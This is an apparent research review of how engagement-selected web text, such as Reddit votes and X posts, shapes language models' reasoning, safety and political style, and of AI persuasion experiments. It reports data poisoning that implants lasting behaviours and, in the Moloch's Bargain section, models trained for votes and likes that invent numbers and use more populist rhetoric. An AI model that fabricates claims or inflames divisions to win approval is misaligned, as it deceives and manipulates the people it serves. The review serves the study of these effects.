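*Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) found that the first open copy was "markedly skewed" toward current US news. But it compared the copy with Wikipedia and a broad web crawl, not with Reddit links that scored below 3, so the skew could come from what Reddit users like to share, and the minimum score may have added little.

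**Popular answers as models of quality.** The classifier in Olmo 3 follows a method from *DataComp-LM* (2024), which compared ways of choosing training data. *DataComp-LM* trained its classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from a collection of instructions and answers for AI assistants. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), each paired with the answer that scored highest in users' votes.

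Popular answers set the classifier's standard for good writing, and the classifier applies that standard to the whole web. A page that nobody has visited can score highly if it resembles a popular answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that this favours questions and answers over the prose of books or encyclopedias. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that the words that raise a page's score the most include "Why", "Answer:", "ELI5" and "Edit:", the label forum users add when they change a post.

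Such a classifier can have a large effect. OLMo 2's web data consisted of the 10% of pages that scored highest on one. But ELI5 users vote for simple explanations. Insults got more reposts on X in Törnberg's data, but nothing suggests that they win votes on a forum where people ask for explanations. Selecting text by engagement can favour patient explanation if the engagement comes from people who want things explained.

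**Votes as preference labels.** In post-training, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons can come from paid raters or from votes people cast for other reasons.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses Reddit votes to compare comments. It contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Each comparison consists of a post and two comments on it. The higher-scoring comment counts as better only if it was written later. For example, a comment posted at two o'clock with 50 points beats one posted at noon with 30, because it got more points in less time. If the noon comment had 50 points and the later one 30, the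 dataset would exclude the pair, since the head start could explain the difference.

*WorldPM* (2025) extends the idea to Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. It pairs two randomly chosen answers to the same question and labels the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred.

A comment can have few net votes even when its total engagement, which platforms pay for, is high. Suppose a provocative comment gets 500 upvotes and 450 downvotes, and a helpful one gets 60 upvotes and 5 downvotes. The provocative comment would earn far more under a rule that counted every reaction (950 to 65), but it has a lower net score (50 to 55).

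This protection depends on who votes. In a forum where nearly everyone supports one party, an attack on the other party may get few downvotes. People have little reason to make such attacks when answering the cooking and legal questions in the Stanford dataset, but a developer who collected votes from political forums could end up rewarding them.

Most of this text was selected for engagement but not shaped by payments. WebText, the Stanford dataset and the ELI5 collection that Olmo 3 used all date from before 2023, when Reddit began paying users for popular contributions. They show that votes can influence what a model learns, but not that payments have done so.

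### How selection by popularity would change the Kenyan articles

Numbers from the Kenyan experiment can illustrate what happens when selecting text by popularity favors articles shaped by how their writers were paid. No known corpus was built this way from the site's articles.

Take equal numbers of writers on each contract. For every 100 articles from the writers on a fixed fee, those on pay-per-click published 26, because the new contract cut output by 74%. For every 100 views that the fixed-fee writers drew in total, those on pay-per-click drew 207. If all articles are equally long, the pay-per-click writers' share of the corpus depends on how a developer collects it:

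share when each article counts once = 26 ÷ (100 + 26) = 21%

share when articles count in proportion to views = 207 ÷ (100 + 207) = 67%

Selecting articles by popularity more than triples the pay-per-click writers' share of the corpus, although they published far less than the fixed-fee writers. It also makes the corpus more political, because politics made up about 68% of the pay-per-click writers' articles and 35% of the fixed-fee writers' articles. Political articles make up 42% of the corpus if each article counts once, and 57% if articles are weighted by views, assuming political articles get the same number of views as other articles by writers on the same contract. The second figure would be higher if political articles got more views than the others.

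A real corpus would usually fall nearer to the lower figures, because a deduplicated web crawl includes an article once, whether 500 people or 50,000 have read it. A dataset of links that people shared would move toward the higher figures, but a low threshold for inclusion, such as WebText's, would not weight articles in full proportion to their views. The effect would be largest if a platform trained on its own most-viewed posts, and developers have disclosed least about this kind of training.

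### How AI-written posts return as training text

Some of the people who write for payouts now use language models to do it. Their posts can then become training data in four steps:

1. A creator asks a model for many posts on subjects that get attention.
2. The creator publishes them, and readers and ranking algorithms make a few of them popular.
3. A crawler copies the posts, or the platform adds them to its own training data.
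4. A developer trains a new model on the collection, and creators use that model to write more posts.

Xing and colleagues mention model collapse, a general danger of such loops. Models reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so each generation trained on the previous one's output can lose some of the rarer patterns in human writing. Payouts add to this selection by giving creators a reason to keep producing whatever became popular.

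This selection could build up from one model to the next. In the first section's example, divisive posts were three times as likely as others to become popular, so they made up 10% of all posts but 25% of the popular ones. If a model had written those posts, and a second model trained only on the popular ones and imitated them perfectly, 25% of the second model's posts would be divisive, as would 50% of its popular posts. After one more round, 75% of the popular posts would be divisive.

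In real training, other text dilutes this effect. If the popular AI-written posts made up 1% of the second model's corpus and 10% of the remaining text was divisive, the divisive share of the whole corpus would rise only from 10% to 10.15%. The loop would matter much more in continual pretraining on a platform's recent posts, where there might be little other text.

Even a small share of training data can do harm. Xing and colleagues cite an experiment in which manipulating 0.1% of pretraining data implanted behaviours that survived later training. But the experimenters designed that data to implant the behaviours, whereas creators who want payouts are writing for readers.

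Standard cleaning may remove less AI-written text than expected. Deduplication removes copies of a successful post, but a model can reword the post a thousand times, and versions that differ enough will all remain. Quality classifiers may favour AI-written text because the examples of good text they are trained on include so much writing by and for AI assistants. *Predictive Data Selection* found "Additionally," and "assistant." among the strongest signs of quality in the DataComp-LM classifier. A fluent AI-written article might therefore outscore a clumsy human one, though the study did not test this.

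X could collect this writing for training without crawling the web. Its 2024 setting covered both users' posts and the answers Grok gave them, so X could train on a Grok answer even if nobody published it. If a creator did publish it, X would also have a record of how many people saw it and how much it earned.

Developers also deliberately train on AI-written text, such as the rewritten Reddit threads used for Olmo 3. They know which model wrote that text and can test its effects before using it. They lack this information about crawled posts that people generated for a payout, and the Olmo 3 pipeline has no step that separates such posts from human writing.

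## What models learn from popular and partisan text

Developers rarely disclose how much they train on a platform's most popular posts, but researchers can train a model on such posts and measure how it changes. Xing and colleagues did this in their "Brain Rot" experiment, named after a slang term for what too much trivial online content does to people. Other researchers have trained models on partisan news, forum posts and tweets.

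### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing and colleagues started with four post-trained models, one Llama and three Qwen, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

1. They gave copies of each model continual pretraining on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter posts. One copy saw only junk (short, popular posts), another only control text (long posts with no reactions), and others a mixture.
2. They trained every copy on the same 5,000 examples of instructions and answers, because the tweets had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.
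3. They tested reasoning on school science questions, the ability to find information in long documents, compliance with harmful requests, and personality.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, the model that changed most. The maximum for every score is 100. A higher risk score means the model complied more with harmful requests. Two rows come from additional checks that used the same amount of training text, taken from random tweets or from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages.

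| Training text | Science questions | Long documents | Risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 | — |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | — |
| Control only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
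| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Accuracy on the science questions fell steadily as the share of junk posts rose, which is good evidence that something about those posts caused the decline. The safety results were less regular, with risk jumping between 20% and 50% junk and then staying about the same.

The three Qwen models changed less. Their accuracy on the science questions was 4 to 7 points lower after junk than after control text, compared with 15 points for Llama. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 5 points on a version of the questions without step-by-step reasoning. But it was compared with the original model rather than with one trained on control text, so some of the loss could have come from training on any tweets.

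Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with posts that a language model had labelled as junk or high quality. The effects were mostly smaller. Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 76.6% to 67.7% when all the text was junk, but was 77.6% when 80% of it was junk.

**Personality.** The psychopathy result is the most striking and the least reliable. The score comes from multiple-choice questions about what the model would do in everyday situations. Llama's score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk (short, popular posts), but it also rose to 39.7, about half as much, after training on control tweets that nobody had reacted to. None of the Qwen models scored above 12.2 after training only on junk, and one dropped from 21.5 to 2.1. When posts were sorted by quality instead, Llama scored 25.8 after high-quality posts, 9.3 after a mixture with 80% junk and 46.1 after junk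 alone, which looks more like instability than a dose response.

### How much of the damage comes from popularity

The junk posts were both short and popular. To separate the effects of the two properties, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on posts selected by either length or popularity alone. The table gives the difference in points between the junk and control versions.

| | Short instead of long | Popular instead of ignored | Both |
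|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| Long documents | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
| Risk | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

A post's popularity mattered more than its length for reasoning, but most of the safety effect was tied to length. A developer who wanted to avoid the rise in compliance with harmful requests would therefore do better to remove short posts than popular ones.

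Training on short, popular posts also changed how Llama failed. It answered without reasoning in 75% of its failures, compared with 30% after training on posts selected only for being short. Such a model might also write less developed arguments when asked to persuade, but Xing and colleagues did not test that.

Random tweets, with no selection for popularity, account for about three-quarters of the total decline on long documents and of the total rise in risk. On the science questions, random tweets and ordinary web pages were equally harmful. Selecting short, popular posts instead of random ones lowered the model's scores by another 10 points on the science questions and 5 on long documents, and raised risk by another 6 points. This smaller difference is the relevant one for a developer who has already decided to train on X posts and is choosing which to include.

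The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. With a rate one-tenth as high, the gap between junk and control on long documents shrank from 19 points to 4.

### Attempts to repair the model

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to restore the Llama model that had trained only on junk. When they had it list its own reasoning errors and try again, its error rate went up. When GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote the criticism instead, Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model after six rounds. But GPT-4o-mini could also point out factual and logical mistakes, so this result doesn't prove that Llama had kept its old abilities.

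Further training helped only partly. Instruction examples worked better than clean web text or control tweets, but even with up to 50,000 of them, containing 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, the model still trailed the original. The gap fell from about 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions, from about 23 to 9 on long documents, and from about 27 to 17.4 on risk. The training therefore repaired much of the damage on long documents but little of the damage to reasoning.

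Some of the remaining gap may not come from junk, because training on control tweets also left the model 4 to 7 points worse than the original. A fairer test would be to apply the same repairs to the copy trained on control tweets and check whether it recovers fully.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment is very weak evidence about payment-shaped text, because its posts date from 2021 to 2023, mostly before X began to pay creators.

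The study also did not measure divisive rhetoric. The junk posts were somewhat angrier and more negative than the control posts. On scales from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.016 for anger, against 0.003 for the control posts, and 0.175 for negative sentiment, against 0.058. Toxicity was low in both sets, at 0.052 for the junk posts and 0.031 for the control posts. Xing and colleagues suggest that these differences may have contributed to the personality results. But they did not ask the models to write about politics, so we don't know whether the models became more hostile to any group.

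The order of training matters too. Xing and colleagues took models that had already completed post-training and trained them on tweets, then briefly on instruction examples. The tweets could therefore have weakened the earlier safety training. The same effect would explain why even clean web pages raised Llama's risk score from 61.4 to 75.2. The result applies better to a company that keeps updating a finished chatbot with recent posts than to one that includes some tweets among trillions of other tokens.

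### Training on partisan news, forums and tweets

Before the Brain Rot experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of partisan text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models on six collections of text: left-wing, right-wing and neutral, each from news sites and from Reddit. The models were GPT-2, which writes text, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. They then measured the models' agreement with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places a respondent on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

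The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Most of the shifts were small. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.6 points, and news articles changed it by 0.64. The main exception was left-wing Reddit text, which moved that score from 2.97 to −3.03. More text and more passes over it did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

Feng and colleagues first removed posts that a classifier had labeled hateful, so their experiment shows that a model can pick up political leanings from fairly polite text. For the same reason, the experiment is a poor test of whether models learn hostility.

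They also split the collections at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump first took office. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the political centre. A model can thus reflect a change in how people write between two periods, which a study of payments would need. But much else changed in American politics around that date.

Tweets are more informative about hostility between parties. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one version of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by committed Republicans and another on the same number by committed Democrats, then prompted both for opinions about public figures and social groups. According to *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026), each model rated the other party's politicians poorly, and the Republican model was more negative overall.

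In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues used the same tweets in the closest existing test of whether models learn divisive rhetoric. They further trained twelve models of up to 3 billion parameters on the tweets, using next-token prediction. Before and after this training, they had each model complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", and a classifier labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

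Even before the training, the odds of a "They are" sentence being negative were 1.83 times those of a "We are" sentence. After the training, the ratio was 6.5. If 10% of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, about 17% of its "They are" sentences would be negative at the first ratio and 42% at the second. Praise for the model's own side also increased, but by less. One Republican version of GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and a Democratic version wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

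Hu and colleagues then removed sentences that were negative about "them" or positive about "us" from the tweets and trained GPT-2 again. Removing half of these sentences made little difference, but removing all of them returned the bias to about its original level or below it. This is strong evidence that GPT-2 learned the hostility from these particular sentences. Removing them would not have helped if the tweet format had been responsible, as it was for much of the damage in the Brain Rot experiment.

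The measure is crude, though. "They are recovering from a terrible flood" may count as negative although it is sympathetic. Completing a two-word prompt is also very different from writing an argument for a reader, and the models were small and had no post-training after training on the tweets. Jiang and colleagues published their work in 2022, too early for any of the tweets to have been written for X's payments.

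### A learned opinion is different from a learned style

"A higher top tax rate would pay for more nurses" and "The rich and their party have robbed our hospitals" support the same policy, but only the second is divisive. A model could learn either the opinion or the style without the other. A user who asks for a message in favour of a tax rise has already chosen the opinion, so the model mainly contributes the style.

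Most research on political training data measures opinions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the corpora behind the open models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to classify the documents and found that about 6% of those from Olmo 3's pretraining data leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, with 1.7 to 2.6 times as many in the pretraining data.

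Researchers compared the positions in training documents with those of the models trained on them, across eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in many different wordings. The correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3, it was already 0.92 before post-training.

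The match between models' opinions and their training data is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would also match a corpus it had never seen. The comparison covered only eight issues, and Pythia's correlation, 0.66, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ceron and colleagues point out that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model. A corpus full of calm arguments for welfare could also produce the same score as one full of attacks on people who oppose it.

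The opinions a model gives also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models with questions that used either side's preferred terms. Changing only the terms moved the models' answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and building one side's assumptions into the question moved them by 1.14. In open-weight models, changing the terms reversed the position in 16.9% of the comparisons. A user's stated ideology shifted the answers more than the user's race, gender, age or education did. A test of divisive style should therefore use neutral wording, or it may measure how readily the model copies the person asking.

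Opinion and style may be linked inside a model. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found a direction in a model's internal activity that separated Republican from Democratic text, then strengthened or removed it while the model was writing. The model sometimes reversed its position, and it also changed its register and invented authorities to cite. If one internal feature affects both opinion and style, training that shifts a model's opinions could also change its style. But Tam altered the model's activity directly, and ordinary training might not have the same effect.

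### Whether post-training removes, hides or adds these tendencies

People mostly use models that have gone through post-training, so a bias learned in pretraining matters less if post-training removes it. Hu and colleagues compared raw models with post-trained versions of the same or related models. The versions trained on instructions showed less hostility toward "them", and those trained on people's preferences showed less of both biases.

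Neither kind of training eliminated the bias. In real conversations with ChatGPT, Hu and colleagues found that the model's "They are" sentences had 40% higher odds of being negative than its "We are" sentences. For the users' own sentences, the difference was 120%. ChatGPT was less hostile than its users by this measure, although what they wrote may have influenced some of its sentences.

**Toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove.** In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the corpus. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

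Li and colleagues trained one model only on clean text and another on a corpus that was 10% 4chan text. The 4chan model was initially more toxic, scoring 49.5 compared with 41.4 for the clean one. After both models were trained to prefer the better of two answers, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 27.5 compared with 38.9. They argue that a model that has seen enough toxic text represents toxicity as a more distinct concept, so later training can suppress it with fewer side effects.

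This is evidence that more hostile text in a corpus doesn't always make a chatbot more hostile. But obvious abuse may be easier to recognise and suppress than divisive rhetoric that contains no rude words. Li and colleagues also cite research showing that preference training bypasses the mechanism for producing toxic text without removing it, so later training or tampering can make the model produce such text again.

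**Some tendencies persist.** *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn how an AI should behave from stories and articles about AI. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 500 billion tokens. One version was also trained on documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and another on documents in which AI systems behaved well. Each set made up about 1% of the data. The researchers then gave the models the same post-training and asked them to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

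Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the model pretrained with bad examples and 9% for the one pretrained with good examples. After post-training, and with an instruction to behave well, the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time and the one pretrained with good examples 9%. A habit learned from 1% of the pretraining text can therefore survive later training.

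The bad examples had a weaker effect. They made no difference on scenarios that the added documents didn't cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. This resembles the 4chan result. However, Tice and colleagues also found that some ways of adding bad examples caused a lasting increase in bad choices, so a developer can't count on post-training to reverse the effect.

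Documents about AI may influence a chatbot more directly than tweets do, because they describe the kind of character the chatbot plays. If Marks and colleagues are right about post-training, a chatbot that learned a style from angry partisans' tweets might use it only when asked.

**Post-training can also add opinions.** In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues repeatedly asked models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion during post-training. The choice of example answers strongly affected their responses, often very early in training. A Llama model became much more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, but more supportive when trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers.

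Standard preference training changed these positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express similar values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that clearly disagreed, preference training could change a model's positions considerably. If the preferred answers were regularly the more divisive ones, this training could presumably teach a divisive style.

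Post-training data can also be more politically lopsided than web text. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in its example answers, and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. A chatbot's political slant could therefore come from a few thousand example answers unrelated to social media.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a model would learn divisive rhetoric from enough partisan posts, but they don't show how much would remain in an ordinary chatbot after post-training. Hu and colleagues tested for hostility but didn't post-train their partisan models, while Tice and colleagues and Li and colleagues used post-training but tested other traits.

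### The missing experiment

None of these researchers compared text that people wrote with and without the prospect of pay. Such an experiment would need four collections of posts from one platform: posts by creators whom the payment scheme covered, from before and after it began, and posts from the same two periods by similar creators whom it excluded. It could proceed as follows:

1. Match the collections for total tokens, length of post and subject. Do not select posts by popularity, since that would mix the effect of pay with the effect of engagement selection.
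2. Give copies of one open model continual pretraining on each collection, mixed with ordinary web text. Repeat each run several times, because two runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models.
3. Put all the copies through the same post-training, and keep the versions from before this step for comparison.
4. Ask every model, in neutral words, for persuasive messages on both sides of many political issues.
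5. Have people who do not know which model wrote a message judge whether it attacks or blames an opposing group.

The effect of pay is the change among paid creators beyond the change among unpaid ones:

effect of pay = (paid after − paid before) − (unpaid after − unpaid before)

Suppose 20% of the model's messages attack an opposing group when it is trained on paid creators' earlier posts, and 30% do when it is trained on their later posts. If the figures for unpaid creators are 18% and 25%, the effect of pay is 10 − 7 = 3 percentage points. The other 7 points would reflect other changes between the two periods, such as an approaching election.

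Researchers would need about 6,000 messages for each of the four collections to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, even if repeated training runs gave identical results. They would probably use a classifier for most of the messages and have people check a sample.

Matching collections by subject would leave out any effect payment has on which subjects creators choose. If payment moves creators from gardening to politics, the training text will contain more political argument even if each political post is no more hostile than before. Researchers could run a second version with the subjects as the creators chose them, and compare the two results to see how much of the change came from subject and how much from tone.

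The main obstacle is getting the text, because researchers don't know which accounts X paid. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, because Li and colleagues pretrained each of their models from scratch in under 12 hours on 16 processors, and continual pretraining on a few million tokens takes much less.

The Kenyan news site is a better starting point because it randomly assigned writers to pay-per-click or a fixed fee. From the published averages, the 74 pay-per-click writers produced about 1,800 articles in five months. At up to 500 words each, those articles total at most 900,000 words, or around 1.2 million tokens, which is about as much as Xing and colleagues used for each of their training sets. The fixed-fee writers produced more than that.

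If the site released the articles, researchers could train matched models on the two groups' writing and compare the results, without needing text from an earlier period. They would have to prompt the models for messages about Kenyan politics, where the articles are most likely to make a difference. The experiment would test only one site during one disputed election, and the pay-per-click articles may not have been more divisive than the others. But any consistent difference between the models would come from how the site paid its writers, and no existing study of a language model can show that payment caused such a difference.

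## Whether divisive rhetoric makes AI more persuasive

A message can change a reader's opinion, win likes and reposts, or make the reader dislike an opposing group. A style that does one of these things may fail at the others.

Suppose 500 supporters and 500 opponents of a new tax read a message in favour of it and rate their support from 0 to 100. A calm message with plenty of evidence raises support by 1 point among supporters and 5 among opponents, an average of 3, and 20 people repost it. A message that blames the other party for the state of the hospitals raises support by 3 points among supporters but lowers it by 2 among opponents, an average gain of half a point, and 60 people repost it. These numbers are invented, but they show how a less persuasive message can earn its writer more. The ratings and reposts don't measure whether supporters now think worse of opponents.

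No large experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to AI messages that differed only in whether they attacked an opposing group. The evidence comes from experiments that compared other styles of persuasion, and most of those experiments measured only one or two of the three outcomes.

### Facts persuade more than moral reframing

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

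The researchers randomly picked one of eight prompts for each conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by an average of 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Prompts to use moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing (listening without judgment and exchanging personal experiences) were less persuasive than the basic prompt.

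Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. More claims also meant more errors. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate with other prompts but only 62% with the information prompt. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to invent information produced more false claims without a detectable gain in persuasion.

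A model can therefore persuade well without attacking anyone. But none of the eight prompts included an instruction to attack, and moral reframing is close to the opposite of divisive rhetoric, since it appeals to what the listener already values. Its poor result is weak evidence about how well messages persuade when they accuse the other side of cruelty or greed.

The follow-up study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters, who were paid to prepare, shifted people's views on British policy issues by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

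In 71% of the human conversations in that study, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even though it used fewer intensifying words.

Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

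In a *Nature* article published in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade voters about candidates. They had 2,306 US citizens talk with a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and told the model to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points out of 100 toward Trump, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, Science in Poland reported. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

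Because every model was respectful, these experiments can't show whether a hostile one would have been more persuasive. There is some reason to expect it to be less persuasive with opponents. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. A model that attacks one party will probably look biased to that party's supporters.

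These results are also mostly about conversations, whereas creators earn money from posts. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found in three experiments with 4,829 participants that people do change their minds after reading AI-written messages, even on polarized issues such as a ban on assault weapons. But in the study of 19 models, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A 30-word post has no room for 37 claims, so the advantage of facts may be much smaller on social media. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or personalised messages over a generic one, though their study was smaller.

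### What emotional language adds

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites work by Carrasco-Farre which found that language models use more moral language than people do when they argue. A message can use moral language without being divisive, for example by appealing to fairness without accusing anyone of being unfair.

Emotional language seems to make little difference to how persuasive an argument is. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people who had a financial reason to persuade. The models wrote longer and more complex messages, with more conviction and less hedging, but a message's emotional content had no significant effect on its persuasiveness.

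*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) tested whether emotion makes arguments more convincing by changing the emotional intensity of English and German arguments while keeping their meaning. In more than half of the cases, people's judgments did not change. When emotion did have an effect, it made arguments more convincing more often than it made them less convincing.

Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of emotion and reasoning by changing the prompt. In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), prompts for emotional persuasion produced more expressive language than prompts for rational persuasion, as expected, but also more linguistic signs of rational argument. If an emotional prompt also leads a model to give more reasons, those reasons could explain any gain in persuasion.

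None of these comparisons separated divisive emotional appeals, such as contempt for a political party, from other emotional appeals, such as pity for a patient.

### Persuading people to act

A campaign often wants its existing supporters to do something, such as vote or donate, and facts may be less useful for this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people across two experiments. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

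The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Arousing emotion raised it by somewhere between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it did not stand out.

The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. With so few conditions, though, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation.

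The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support a petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who did. Divisive rhetoric might therefore rally people who already agree, even if it repels everyone else. This is consistent with what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter, where readers objected much more to attacks on their own side than to attacks on the other. But the petition experiments did not test attacks on opponents, and the eight strategies produced similar results.

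Other kinds of facts can also move people to act. In the follow-up with human experts, a model described what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. People who listened to the model gave an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus on average, compared with an extra 7 pence from those who listened to professional canvassers.

### Moloch's Bargain: training models to win votes and likes

The experiments so far mostly used models as their developers had released them and varied the prompts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts.

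1. The model received a real congressional candidate's biography or a news article and wrote two versions of a campaign statement or post. The prompt told it to be compelling, or to get the most likes, while staying faithful to the source.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, gave their thoughts on the two versions and chose which they would vote for or like.
3. The researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained it to predict each simulated person's thoughts.
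4. The trained model competed against the original one on biographies or articles it had not seen in training.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for several problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem and the gain in votes or likes over an even split. A gain of 4.9 means the trained model won 54.9% of the choices against the original.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
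|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Campaign statements** | | | | | | |
| Gain in votes | — | +2.4 | +3.0 | — | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Numbers not in the source | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| **Social media posts** | | | | | | |
| Gain in likes | — | +5.4 | +7.5 | — | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Numbers not in the source | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
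| Encouraging unsafe or illegal acts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Populist language became more common in both models under both methods. In one example, the original model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But the overall change was small. The largest increase was 3.3 percentage points, or about 34 more populist statements among the 1,024 candidates tested.

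The results for social media posts conflict. Qwen and Llama both gained likes, but the share of posts with unsupported numbers almost tripled for Qwen and fell for Llama.

The abstract, which El and Zou also used when they presented the work at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback. The 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where the gain in votes was only 2.4 points. These two increases are also relative, so 12.5% more populist rhetoric means a rise from 26.7% of statements to 30.0%.

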